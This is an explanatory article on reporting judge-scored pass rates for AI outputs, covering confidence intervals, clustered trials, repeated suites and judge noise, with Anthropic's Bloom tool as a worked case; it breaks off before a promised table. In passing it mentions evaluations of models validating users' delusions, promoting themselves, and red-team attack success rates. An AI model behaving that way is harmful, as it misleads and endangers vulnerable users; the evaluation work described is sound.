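# Reporting the share of AI outputs that an LLM judge scores above a cutoff: sampling error, judge noise and claims of superiority from few trials

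## What does "70% of outputs scored 7 or higher" measure?

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text far faster than people can grade it, so researchers often have a second LLM do the grading. This practice is called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge, which is the grading model with its instructions and settings, gives each text a score, for instance from 1 to 10. The researchers choose a cutoff, the lowest score that counts as a success, and report the share of texts that reach it, called the pass rate. They often use the pass rate as their main evidence that a new method works or that a model misbehaves, sometimes with only 50 to 100 texts.

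### From prompt to percentage

In a hypothetical example, a team has written new instructions that should make a model explain technical questions more clearly to lay readers. The team sends the model these instructions with a question, and the model writes an explanation. The model picks each next word, or piece of a word, at random from candidates with different probabilities, so the same question usually yields a different text on the next run. The team then gives the text to the judge with a rubric that describes what the scores mean, and the judge returns a number. Each text the judge scores counts as one trial.

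After 60 trials the team compares each score with the cutoff, here 7, and divides:

pass rate = texts with a score of 7 or more ÷ all texts = 42 ÷ 60 = 70%

This step discards detail. A 7 and a 10 become the same pass, and a 6 becomes the same fail as a 1.

A 70% rate means little without a comparison, so the team also tests a baseline, the existing method that the new one should beat. Here the baseline is the same model with its old instructions. The same judge scores 60 baseline texts once each. No text from either method gets a 1 or a 2.

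| Score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 7 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method (texts) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 16 | 18 | 7 | 1 | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Baseline (texts) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 33 of 60 (55%) |

The new method leads by 15 percentage points, or nine texts. Many texts scored close to the cutoff, with 25 of the new method's and 24 of the baseline's scoring 6 or 7.

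### A real case: Bloom's elicitation rate

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a tool in December 2025 that automates the procedure. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, which measures how often a model shows a behaviour that the researcher specifies, such as validating a user's delusions. A model first expands the researcher's description into a detailed account of the behaviour, then writes scenarios likely to bring it out. An AI agent acts out each scenario with the target, the model under test, by writing a simulated user's messages and the results of any software tools that the target calls. Each finished conversation, called a rollout, is one trial. A judge model scores it from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour.

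Bloom's main metric, the elicitation rate, is the share of rollouts that score 7 or higher. Passing this cutoff means that the behaviour occurred, so a low rate is better when the behaviour is unwanted. Gupta and colleagues compared 16 models on four behaviours, generating three suites of 100 rollouts for each pairing of model and behaviour.

They used smaller suites to check that the tool can detect a difference. For each of ten odd traits, they compared a baseline Claude model with a version whose system prompt (its standing instructions) told it to show the trait. Neither the agent nor the judge saw that prompt. The researchers ran 50 rollouts on each version, repeated this three times, and found a clear separation for nine of the ten traits. In Anthropic's chart, the rate for defending the dignity of inanimate objects rises from near 0% in the baseline to about 70% in the prompted version.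 The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read those transcripts, they found that the baseline promoted itself about as often as the prompted version. Fifty rollouts are plenty to detect a 70-point difference, but a 15-point lead like the one in the table is much harder to distinguish from chance.

Even in this well-documented case, the scoring rule needs careful reading. The charts count scores of 7 or more, but Gupta and colleagues elsewhere define the rate by scores that exceed a threshold. If that threshold is 7, the definition excludes scores of exactly 7, which 16 of the new method's 60 texts received in the invented data. Anthropic's diagram of the pipeline shows a scale of 0 to 10, not 1 to 10. In the rubric for Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a later reimplementation of the tool, a 7 falls in the middling band of 5 to 7, below the band of 8 to 10. Its documentation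 also shows a ready-made behaviour with only ten scenarios, where a single rollout changes the rate by ten percentage points.

### Other names for the same kind of figure

In red teaming, where testers try to make a model produce forbidden content, this kind of share is usually called the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. In research on chatbots and mental health, the share may be called "prevalence". *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed conversations from 18 users who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and had current models write the next reply. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 10 for a given behaviour, and a separate cutoff for each of 16 behaviours turned the score into a yes or a no.

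"Pass rate" can refer to several rules. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages three judges' scores on a scale from 0 to 5 and passes a response if the mean is at least 4. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a "strict pass rate", which requires an overall score of at least 85% and no component below 3 on a five-point scale. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, reports "pass@1 at threshold τ", the share of attempts whose reward is at least τ, averaged over tasks.

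Samples of about 60 are realistic for current benchmarks with expensive tasks. EverydayBench has 77 tasks, and the healthcare half of DAYJOB has 50. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 60 tasks with three attempts each, and a language model grades the attempts. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two most severe classes, so the pass rule doesn't use a score cutoff.

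### Three quantities behind one percentage

If the team from the example writes "70% of outputs scored 7 or higher" in its summary, the figure can mean three different things.

The observed pass rate, 42/60, is the share of these 60 texts that this judge passed on this occasion. It is exact unless someone miscounted, but it is of little interest by itself because nobody plans to use those texts again.

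The long-run pass rate is the share of texts that the same judge would pass if the team kept generating and scoring them in the same way indefinitely. The team can only estimate this rate, and its estimate is 70%. Another 60 texts would probably not give exactly 42 passes again, because the texts would be different. Sampling error is the difference between the observed and long-run rates that comes from which texts happened to be generated. A 95% confidence interval indicates the likely size of this error. The team computes the interval from its sample, using a procedure that would cover the long-run rate in 95% of repetitions of the whole experiment. With 60 trials, the interval is wide. The error bars in Bloom's charts instead show the standard deviation of the rates from the three suites.

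Generating outputs "in the same way" can mean reusing the same prompts or drawing new ones. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A reported percentage can refer to either, but the uncertainty for the wider population must also account for which questions happened to be in the benchmark. The team in the example cares about technical questions in general, so its long-run rate covers new questions as well as new answers. Bloom writes new scenarios on each run by default, so its long-run rate covers any scenarios the same configuration could produce. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask users to cite the configuration file with any rate.

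The reference pass rate is the share of texts in the same endless stream that careful human raters would pass. It is based on reference labels, the verdicts that researchers treat as correct. Readers who see "70% success" usually have this rate in mind, but a raw count of judge verdicts does not estimate it directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes this point about right-or-wrong answers, for which studies in practice report the fraction that the model judged correct. To estimate the true fraction from the reported one, researchers need the judge's sensitivity (the share of truly passing texts that it passes) and specificity (the share of truly failing texts that it fails). They can estimate both from a calibration set, which contains texts with both a judge verdict and a reference label.

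A short identity keeps the pieces apart:

observed − reference = (observed − long-run) + (long-run − reference)

More trials tend to shrink the first bracket but not the second. If the judge would pass 70% of the texts in the long run and careful humans only 60%, 60,000 trials would give an estimate very close to 70%, still about ten points above the human figure. An ordinary confidence interval around the judge's pass rate accounts for only the first bracket. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to state which quantity they estimate, whether they have corrected it for the judge's errors, and which sources of randomness their interval reflects.

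Min and colleagues had two people score 84 responses that their panel of three judges had also scored. The human raters passed 16.7% of the responses, and the study's agreement figures imply that the panel passed 22.6% (19 of 84). The panel failed some responses that the humans passed, but it more often passed responses that the humans failed. The two human raters agreed with each other on only 81% of the pass or fail verdicts, so the reference labels are also judgments on which careful people can differ.

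A judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores even if the judge passes a different share of texts. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and found that their best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked them much as they did, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means identical order. But a judge that added one point to every score would keep the same order and still pass more texts. It is more relevant to check whether the judge and humans place each text on the same side of the cutoff. Gupta and colleagues checked this more coarsely, by grouping scores into bands of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10, and found the most consistent agreement in the lowest and highest bands. This is encouraging, but 40 transcripts spread over 12 behaviours provide little evidence about any single behaviour.

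The gap between the observed rate and the long-run rate depends mainly on the number of trials, but also on judge noise, the variation in a judge's scores when it rates the same text repeatedly. The gap between the long-run rate and the reference rate comes from judge bias, a consistent difference between the judge's verdicts and the reference labels. Neither gap is defined until the rating scale and cutoff are set, because they determine what counts as a pass. In a comparison of two methods, both gaps arise for each method, and the judge may be more lenient towards one method's texts.

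### Is the new method better?

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a case much like the one in the table, in which a new attack method succeeds in 65% of attempts and an older one in 40%. They distinguish three kinds of claim researchers might make from such numbers. A descriptive claim is about only the trials that were run, an inferential claim is about the wider population those trials stand for, and an evaluative claim is that one method is superior.

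For the invented data, the descriptive claim is true: the judge passed 42 texts from the new method and 33 from the baseline. The inferential claim is that the new method would stay ahead if the team generated more texts. A lead of nine texts out of 60 may or may not be enough to support that. The evaluative claim, that the new instructions produce clearer explanations, also requires that careful human raters would favor the new method and that the rubric captures what makes an explanation clear. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the last requirement with a deliberately silly criterion that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Even if a judge applied that rule without error, the resulting percentage would be useless as a measure of safety.

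## How uncertain is a percentage from 60 trials?

With 60 independent trials, an observed pass rate of 70% is compatible with a long-run rate from about 57% to 80%. If the 60 texts answer only a dozen different questions, the range can widen to roughly 50% to 90%. Readers often have to work this out themselves, since only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026).

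### The standard error

Suppose that each trial passes with probability p, the long-run pass rate, and that no trial affects another. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, so that the average over all trials is the observed pass rate. A single trial lands 1 − p above its mean with probability p, and p below its mean with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

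p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent trials add up, so the number of passes in n trials has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n turns it into a rate and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between an observed pass rate and the long-run rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The team doesn't know p, so it uses the observed rate instead. For the new method, √(0.7 × 0.3/60) is 0.059, or 5.9 percentage points. For the baseline, which passed 33 of 60 trials, the same formula gives 6.4 points.

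The central limit theorem (CLT) implies that when n is large, observed rates roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around the long-run rate. A normally distributed value lies within 1.96 standard errors of its mean 95% of the time, so the textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 42 passes out of 60, that gives 70% ± 11.6 points, or 58.4% to 81.6%.

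The interval narrows with the square root of n, so a team needs four times as many trials to halve its width. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study of automatically generated control policies for robots, bases each success rate on ten trials and lists the interval for every possible number of successes. Seven successes out of ten give the same 70% as in the example, but with a wider interval, from 40% to 89%.

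### Why the textbook formula fails near 0% and 100%

If none of the 60 texts pass, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the team had proved that no text could ever pass. With 57 passes, it gives an interval from 89.5% to 100.5%, which includes impossible values. With 60 texts, the interval extends below 0% or above 100% whenever one to three texts pass or one to three fail.

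Both faults appeared when Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, computed intervals for a benchmark of 20 tasks in which language models had to spell out strings of letters with 26 software tools, one for each letter. Some of the textbook intervals had zero width and others extended past the end of the scale.

The formula estimates the standard error from the observed rate, and near 0% or 100% a small chance difference in the number of passes changes that estimate a lot. Suppose the long-run rate is 5%. In 19% of experiments with 60 trials, there will be at most one pass. The interval's upper limit is then 4.9% with one pass or 0% with none, so it misses the long-run rate in both cases. It misses because having too few passes makes the estimated rate too low and the interval too narrow.

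### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, avoids this by computing the standard error from the candidate long-run rate, not from the observed one. It contains every rate p for which the observed rate p̂ lies within z = 1.96 standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With k passes in n trials, they are

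centre = (k + z²/2)/(n + z²)

half-width = z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)/(n + z²)

Since z² is 3.84, the calculation for the new method goes as follows:

1. The centre is (42 + 1.92)/(60 + 3.84) = 43.92/63.84 = 68.8%.
2. Under the root, 42 × 18/60 + 0.96 = 13.56, and its square root is 3.68.
3. The half-width is 1.96 × 3.68/63.84 = 11.3 points.
4. The interval runs from 57.5% to 80.1%.

For the baseline, the same steps give 42.5% to 66.9%. The centre of a Wilson interval is the pass rate the team would get after adding about two passes and two fails to its data. This pulls the centre slightly towards 50% and stops the interval from shrinking to zero width when every trial has the same outcome. The overlap between the two methods' intervals doesn't settle whether the new method is better. That requires an interval for the difference between their pass rates.

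The Clopper-Pearson interval, which statisticians usually call "exact", uses the binomial distribution (the probabilities of each possible number of passes) directly instead of approximating it with a bell curve. Its lower end is the long-run rate at which 42 or more passes would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which 42 or fewer would have that probability. Software computes both ends from beta distributions, which describe values between 0 and 1. For k passes in n trials, the lower end is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), and the upper end is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). The method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the long-run rate is. It usually covers more than 95%, which makes the interval wider than it needs to be, and Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) call it "wastefully conservative" in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial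 Proportion*.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the team believed about the pass rate before the experiment. If the team treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after k passes in n trials its belief follows the distribution Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). For 42 passes in 60 trials, this is Beta(43, 19), and the 95% interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The long-run rate lies inside the interval with 95% probability, but only for someone who accepts the prior. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way. The Jeffreys prior, a popular alternative, adds half a pass and half a fail instead of one of each, which makes little difference at this sample size.

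The table compares the four methods for 60 independent trials.

| Passes | Observed rate | Textbook ± formula | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 6.0% | 0% to 6.0% | 0.0% to 5.9% |
| 3 | 5% | −0.5% to 10.5% | 1.7% to 13.7% | 1.0% to 13.9% | 1.8% to 13.7% |
| 30 | 50% | 37.3% to 62.7% | 37.7% to 62.3% | 36.8% to 63.2% | 37.7% to 62.3% |
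| 42 | 70% | 58.4% to 81.6% | 57.5% to 80.1% | 56.8% to 81.2% | 57.4% to 80.1% |
| 57 | 95% | 89.5% to 100.5% | 86.3% to 98.3% | 86.1% to 99.0% | 86.3% to 98.2% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 94.0% to 100% | 94.0% to 100% | 94.1% to 100.0% |

In the middle rows, the choice of method moves the ends of the interval by less than two points, which is small for an interval more than 20 points wide. In the outer rows, the textbook formula is clearly wrong, and the other three methods nearly agree.

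### What zero passes out of 60 allow

The top row matters most in safety testing, where a "pass" may mean that a model did something harmful. If the long-run rate of harmful outputs is p, the chance of seeing none in 60 independent trials is (1 − p)⁶⁰. At a rate of 1%, that chance is 55%, so a test of this size would miss the behaviour more often than not. At 6%, the chance is 2.4%. The upper limit of the exact interval is the rate at which this chance is 2.5%, which is just below 6%.

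So a clean test of 60 trials is consistent with a long-run rate of up to about 6%, or one conversation in 17. The common shortcut 3/n gives 5%, which is lower because it allows a 5% chance of a clean result at the limit instead of 2.5%. A report of "0% harmful outputs" from 60 trials supports the claim that the behaviour is uncommon under the test conditions, but it doesn't rule out a rate of several per cent, which could matter a great deal for a model with millions of users.

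### Does the choice of formula matter at 60 trials?

Published advice appears to conflict. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem (CLT) and the textbook interval of ±1.96 standard errors. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using the CLT with fewer than a few hundred data points.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with known pass rates and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials), and repeated the experiment five times. Even at 100 trials, the CLT-based 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came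 close to 95% at all four sizes, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend using one of them.

The figure of 92.5% is an average over all true rates, and most of the shortfall from 95% comes from data sets in which every output passes or every output fails. When all true rates are equally likely, every count from 0 to 100 passes is equally likely too, so two data sets in 101 are of this kind. Their CLT intervals have zero width and never contain the true rate, which accounts for about two of the missing two and a half points. The simulation also somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because it draws the true rates from the prior that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues checked other distributions of true rates and found that Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as CLT coverage.

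An exact calculation for 60 trials shows where the formula matters. For a given long-run rate, one adds up the binomial probabilities of all the counts whose interval contains that rate:

| Long-run rate | Coverage of the textbook formula | Coverage of Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| 95% (or 5%) | 80.6% | 97.0% |

At a long-run rate of 70%, the textbook formula does slightly better than Wilson's. With 35 passes, Wilson's upper limit is 69.9%, which just excludes the long-run rate, while the textbook limit of 70.8% includes it. Because the number of passes has to be a whole number, near-misses like this make any such method's coverage jump as the long-run rate or the number of trials changes. The jumps are largest for the textbook formula. Brown and colleagues found that with 100 trials, it covers a long-run rate of 10.6% in 95.2% of experiments but a rate of 10.7% in only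 91.1%. Coverage drops because six passes, which occur about 4% of the time, give an upper limit of 10.65%. More trials don't reliably improve coverage. At a long-run rate of 50%, it falls from 95.1% with 17 trials to 91.9% with 40.

Arawjo's simulations, with sample sizes of 50 and 80, come closest to the 60 trials considered here. On samples from real benchmark results, the textbook intervals covered the true rate 92.9% and 94.0% of the time. On artificial data, coverage was only 87.5% and 90.1%, but seven of the twelve pass rates in that test were at most 10% or at least 90%. Coverage for Wilson intervals stayed between 95% and 96% in all four cases. Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail data and advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 trials.

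The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Miller's advice is for evaluations with "a large number of questions", and the benchmarks in the paper's examples have between 164 and 9,622. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the CLT usually works when its assumptions hold. But they argue that it is hard to tell in advance whether a sample is large enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to compute and work just as well in large samples. Either formula is fine for 42 passes out of 60, but for 57 passes the textbook formula puts the lower limit more than three points too high. A team rarely knows beforehand what its pass rate will be, so Wilson is the sensible default. For more than 40 trials, Brown and colleagues suggest an even simpler option, adding two passes and two fails and then applying the textbook formula. For the new method's 42 passes out of 60, this gives 57.4% to 80.1%, almost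 exactly the Wilson interval.

### When the trials are not independent

All these intervals assume 60 independent trials. Suppose instead that the team wrote only 12 questions and had the model answer each five times. Some questions are easier to explain than others, so the five answers to one question tend to pass or fail together. After seeing four answers to an easy question, the team learns little from the fifth.

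The within-prompt correlation ρ measures how strongly the verdicts on answers to the same question tend to agree. At 0 they agree no more often than verdicts on answers to different questions, and at 1 they always agree. With a pass rate of 70% and ρ = 0.3, an answer's probability of passing rises from 70% to 79% if another answer to the same question has passed.

This correlation enlarges the variance of the pass rate. Each answer now shares some of its luck with the other m − 1 answers to its question, where m is the number of answers per question, and the shared part does not average out within the question. The variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

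design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2

The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. It equals the number of trials divided by the design effect, which here is 60/2.2, or about 27. The standard error rises from 5.9 to 8.8 points, and a Wilson interval computed with the effective sample size runs from about 51% to 84%. With 12 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size cannot exceed 12/0.3 = 40, however many answers are generated per question.

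A correlation of 0.3 is not an extreme assumption. Miller reports standard errors for MGSM, a benchmark of mathematics questions that each appear in several languages. Accounting for the grouping of versions by question makes the standard error 1.88 times as large. With ten versions per question, this implies a correlation of about 0.28. Arawjo ran several models five times on standard benchmarks and found a median correlation of about 0.75 between repeated runs on the same item. Most of those benchmarks have fixed right answers, so free-form explanations may vary more from run to run. But if 0.75 applied to the team's data, the design effect would be 4, the effective sample size 15 and the interval about 45% to 87%.

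The effect is larger when trials share more than a question. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models reason in strategic games, repeated trials within the same condition share a prompt, a game and a history of earlier moves. For the four individual models, intervals obtained by resampling whole groups of related trials are a median of 4.1 times as wide as ordinary Wilson intervals. Since width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this is like having about 1/17 as many trials.

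A team needs the wider interval only if its long-run rate is meant to cover new questions, as in the example. For a claim about only these 12 questions, differences in their difficulty add no uncertainty, and the standard error is about 4.9 points, which is less than the simple formula gives.

Trials can also be grouped by something other than the prompt. The replies in DelusionEval come from the conversations of only 18 users, and replies to the same user's messages may well resemble each other. The three attempts that sudo L7 allows on each of its 60 tasks do not make 180 independent trials. Scoring a single text five times would add even less information about the model's pass rate, since the text stays the same.

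### Clustered standard errors

To calculate the design effect, the team needs a value for the correlation, which it usually doesn't know. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, for grouped questions. With them, the team can estimate the effect of grouping from its own data. Miller's formula adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of results in the same group. The term is positive if both results are above the overall average or both are below it, and negative if they are on opposite sides.

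For pass-or-fail data, the formula simplifies to a comparison between the passes for each question and the number expected if all questions were equally hard:

clustered standard error = √(sum over questions of (passes − expected passes)²)/n

Suppose the 42 passes are split across the 12 questions as 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The expected number of passes for each question is 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. The squared differences from 3.5 add up to 27, so the clustered standard error is √27/60, or 8.7 points. That is almost the same as the estimate from the design effect with a correlation of 0.3, and about 1.5 times the 5.9 points from the simple formula.

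The size of the correction varies widely between real benchmarks. Besides MGSM, Miller gives figures for two reading tests that ask several questions about the same passage. The clustered standard error is 1.10 times the simple one for RACE-H and 3.05 times for DROP. A team therefore can't be very confident in a correction factor borrowed from another benchmark.

The method estimates how much groups differ from one observation per group, so here it has only a dozen to work from. If one of the two questions with a single pass had produced four passes instead, the clustered standard error would have dropped from 8.7 to 7.5 points. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions of varying difficulty and found that in small data sets, intervals based on clustered standard errors still missed the true rate too often.

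Two adjustments help a little. The team can average the five verdicts for each question and compute the standard error from the 12 averages, dividing by 11 instead of 12 when estimating their variance. This gives a standard error of 9.0 points. The team can also replace the multiplier 1.96 with 2.20, from the t distribution, to allow for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only 12 averages. The interval then runs from about 50% to 90%. Even with both adjustments, the 12 questions may not represent the full range of difficulty.

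In the simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model with a separate pass rate for each group reached the right coverage at all sizes. The model assumes that these rates scatter around an overall rate. It estimates the overall rate and the amount of scatter by drawing many candidate pairs of values and weighting each pair by how well it predicts the observed passes. The result is encouraging, but the simulated data came from the model that the method assumes, and real questions may not follow it.

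Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, propose a related approach, generalized linear mixed models, which also estimate how much questions differ in difficulty. NIST, which published the work, reports that in simulations and in tests of 22 language models on three popular benchmarks, the mixed models correctly estimated accuracy on the wider population of questions and quantified the uncertainty more efficiently than existing regression-free methods. But mixed models need enough data to distinguish hard questions from chance failures, and Arawjo warns that they are difficult to fit to small samples. The team in the example would do better to use its 60 trials on 60 different questions, with one answer each, than to apply any correction to results from 12 questions.

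### Error bars from three repeated suites

Some researchers run the whole evaluation several times and show how much the results vary. The error bars in Bloom's charts, for example, show the standard deviation across three suites of 100 rollouts. The standard deviation measures how far single values typically lie from their average. If three suites give 66%, 70% and 74%, the average is 70%, the standard deviation is 4 points and the bar runs from 66% to 74%.

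This bar shows how much the rate from one suite tends to vary, so it is not a 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate. A 95% interval calculated from the three rates extends 4.30/√3, or about 2.5, standard deviations to each side of their average, which here gives 60% to 80%. The 4.30 is the value from the t distribution for three measurements, and dividing by √3 accounts for the average of three suites varying less than a single suite. If the suites are independent and their rates roughly normal, a bar of one standard deviation to each side contains the long-run rate only about 77% of the time.

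The length of the bar is very uncertain. If the rates are normally distributed, twice the squared ratio of the observed standard deviation to the true one follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 0.051 to 7.38, so the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from √(2/7.38) = 0.52 to √(2/0.051) = 6.3 times the observed one. For an observed value of 4 points, that is about 2 to 25 points.

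Luck can thus produce large differences between bars in the same chart. With a long-run rate of 70% and independent rollouts, the true standard deviation across suites of 100 is 4.6 points. The standard deviation calculated from three such suites will usually fall between 0.7 and 8.8 points, and in 22% of cases it will be less than half the true value. A short bar for one model and a long one for another are little reason to conclude that the first model behaves more consistently.

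Pooling the three suites in the example gives 210 passes in 300 rollouts, with a Wilson interval of 64.6% to 74.9%. This is much narrower than the interval from the three rates because the variance of a pass rate can be calculated from the rate and the number of rollouts, rather than estimated from three numbers. But the pooled interval is valid only if the rollouts are independent. If the scenarios within a suite resemble each other, it is too narrow, and the suites' rates should vary more than the binomial formula predicts.

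Repeated suites can in principle reveal such extra variation if each suite uses new scenarios, as Bloom's do by default. Three suites that reused the same scenarios would show how much the model's behaviour and the scoring vary from run to run, but not how much the rate depends on the choice of scenarios. Even with new scenarios, three suites are enough to detect only large departures from independence. A standard deviation of 4 points across the suites is close to the 4.6 expected from independent rollouts, but the true standard deviation could plausibly be twice as large.

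## What happens when the judge scores the same text differently each time?

The judge's output is partly random, so it may give a text a 7 on one call and a 6 on the next. With a cutoff of 7, the text passes the first time and fails the second. This noise shifts the long-run pass rate and often shrinks the gap between two methods. The standard error from 60 texts scored once each already includes this noise, and scoring each text repeatedly reduces that error only up to a limit.

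### Which texts flip

Suppose that the judge's scores for one text follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the judge rounds each score to a whole number. If the cutoff is 7, any score of at least 6.5 before rounding passes. A text that averages 7.0 before rounding therefore fails when its score falls more than half a standard deviation below that average, which happens on 31% of calls.

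Texts further from the boundary flip less often, and a less noisy judge flips fewer texts:

| Text's average score | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails, if the noise has SD 1 | 50% | 31% | 16% | 7% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Fails, if the noise has SD 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 2% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The same percentages apply to passes below the boundary. With a standard deviation of 1, a text that averages 6.0 passes on 31% of calls. The effect of judge noise therefore depends on how many texts lie near the cutoff. In the invented data, about 40% of each method's texts scored 6 or 7. Real judges often give higher scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings per response and found that they bunched near the top of the scale, with the better responses often above 8 out of 10. Such responses would rarely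 switch between pass and fail at a cutoff of 7, but many would at a cutoff of 9.

### How noise moves the pass rate

Random variation in the judge's scores causes some texts that should pass to fail, and some that should fail to pass. The pass rate stays the same only if these two errors are equally common, and they usually aren't.

Suppose that the average scores of the new method's texts follow a bell curve centred on 7.3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and those of the baseline follow one centred on 6.69 with the same spread. A noise-free judge, which always gave each text its average score, would pass 70.3% and 55.0% of them. Now add judge noise with a standard deviation of 1. Independent variances add up, so single scores have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1²) = 1.80. The centres stay where they were, 0.80 and 0.19 points above the boundary, but they are now fewer standard deviations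 away from it:

| | Noise-free judge | Judge noise of SD 1 |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.80/1.5 = 0.53 SDs, 70.3% pass | 0.80/1.80 = 0.44 SDs, 67.1% pass |
| Baseline | 0.19/1.5 = 0.13 SDs, 55.0% pass | 0.19/1.80 = 0.11 SDs, 54.2% pass |
| Gap | 15 points | 13 points |

A general approximation doesn't require a bell curve. An error of +e on a text's score has the same effect as lowering the boundary by e. Because the errors average zero, their effects cancel to a first approximation. What remains comes from the curvature of the pass rate as the boundary moves:

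shift in pass rate ≈ −½ × noise variance × slope of the score density at the boundary

The score density is how closely the texts' average scores are packed at each point of the scale. If it rises at the boundary, more texts lie just above the boundary than just below, so noise moves more texts down across it than up, and the rate falls. For the new method, the density's slope at the boundary is 0.082, and the formula gives a drop of 4.1 points. The exact drop is 3.2 points. The formula overestimates it because it is most accurate when the noise is small compared with the spread of the texts' average scores. With a noise SD of 0.5, the formula gives a drop of 1.03 points, and the exact drop is 0.95.

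Judge noise raises the measured rate when more outputs score just below the cutoff than just above it, which is typical of rare behaviours. With the same spreads as before, noise of SD 1 turns a rate of 5% into 8.6%, so a safety test would report many incidents that come only from judge noise. Noise can also widen the gap between two low rates. For example, rates of 1% and 5% become 2.6% and 8.6%, which increases the gap from 4 to 6 percentage points.

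The 42 and 33 passes in the invented data come from single calls, so they already include any judge noise. The scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5. If the judge's noise has an SD of 1, the texts' average scores over repeated calls would have an SD of only √(1.5² − 1²) = 1.12, and a noise-free judge would pass about 76% and 57%. The team can't tell whether the noise is that large, because single calls mix noise with real differences between texts.

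### Why the standard error already includes judge noise

Let π be the chance that a particular text passes on one call. A text far above the boundary has π close to 1, and one on the boundary has π = 0.5. The long-run pass rate p is the average of π over all texts the method could produce.

Suppose the team scores each of n independent texts k times and averages all the pass verdicts. Two sources of variation affect the result:

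1. Texts differ in π, and the team has drawn only n of them. This contributes Var(π), the variance of π across texts.
2. For a given text, one verdict has variance π(1 − π), as in any pass-or-fail trial. The mean of k independent verdicts has variance π(1 − π)/k. Averaged over texts, this contributes E(π(1 − π))/k, where E stands for the average.

The two contributions add up, and averaging over n texts divides their sum by n:

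variance of the pass rate = [Var(π) + E(π(1 − π))/k]/n

With one call per text, the bracket reduces to the ordinary binomial variance, p(1 − p), because Var(π) = E(π²) − p² and E(π(1 − π)) = p − E(π²). The new method's standard error of 5.9 points therefore includes both judge noise and variation from the choice of texts, so adding a separate allowance for noise would count it twice.

The team can separate the two parts by scoring every text twice. Two calls on the same text disagree with probability 2π(1 − π), so half the share of texts whose verdict changes estimates E(π(1 − π)). If 6 of 60 texts change, the estimate is 0.05, and at a pass rate of 70%, Var(π) is about 0.21 − 0.05 = 0.16. The estimate is rough because 6 out of 60 is compatible with a long-run share from about 5% to 20%.

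The table gives standard errors in percentage points for 60 texts at a pass rate of 70%, for a fairly consistent judge and a much noisier one. The last column gives the standard deviation of the pass rate across rounds in which the judge scores each of the same 60 texts once.

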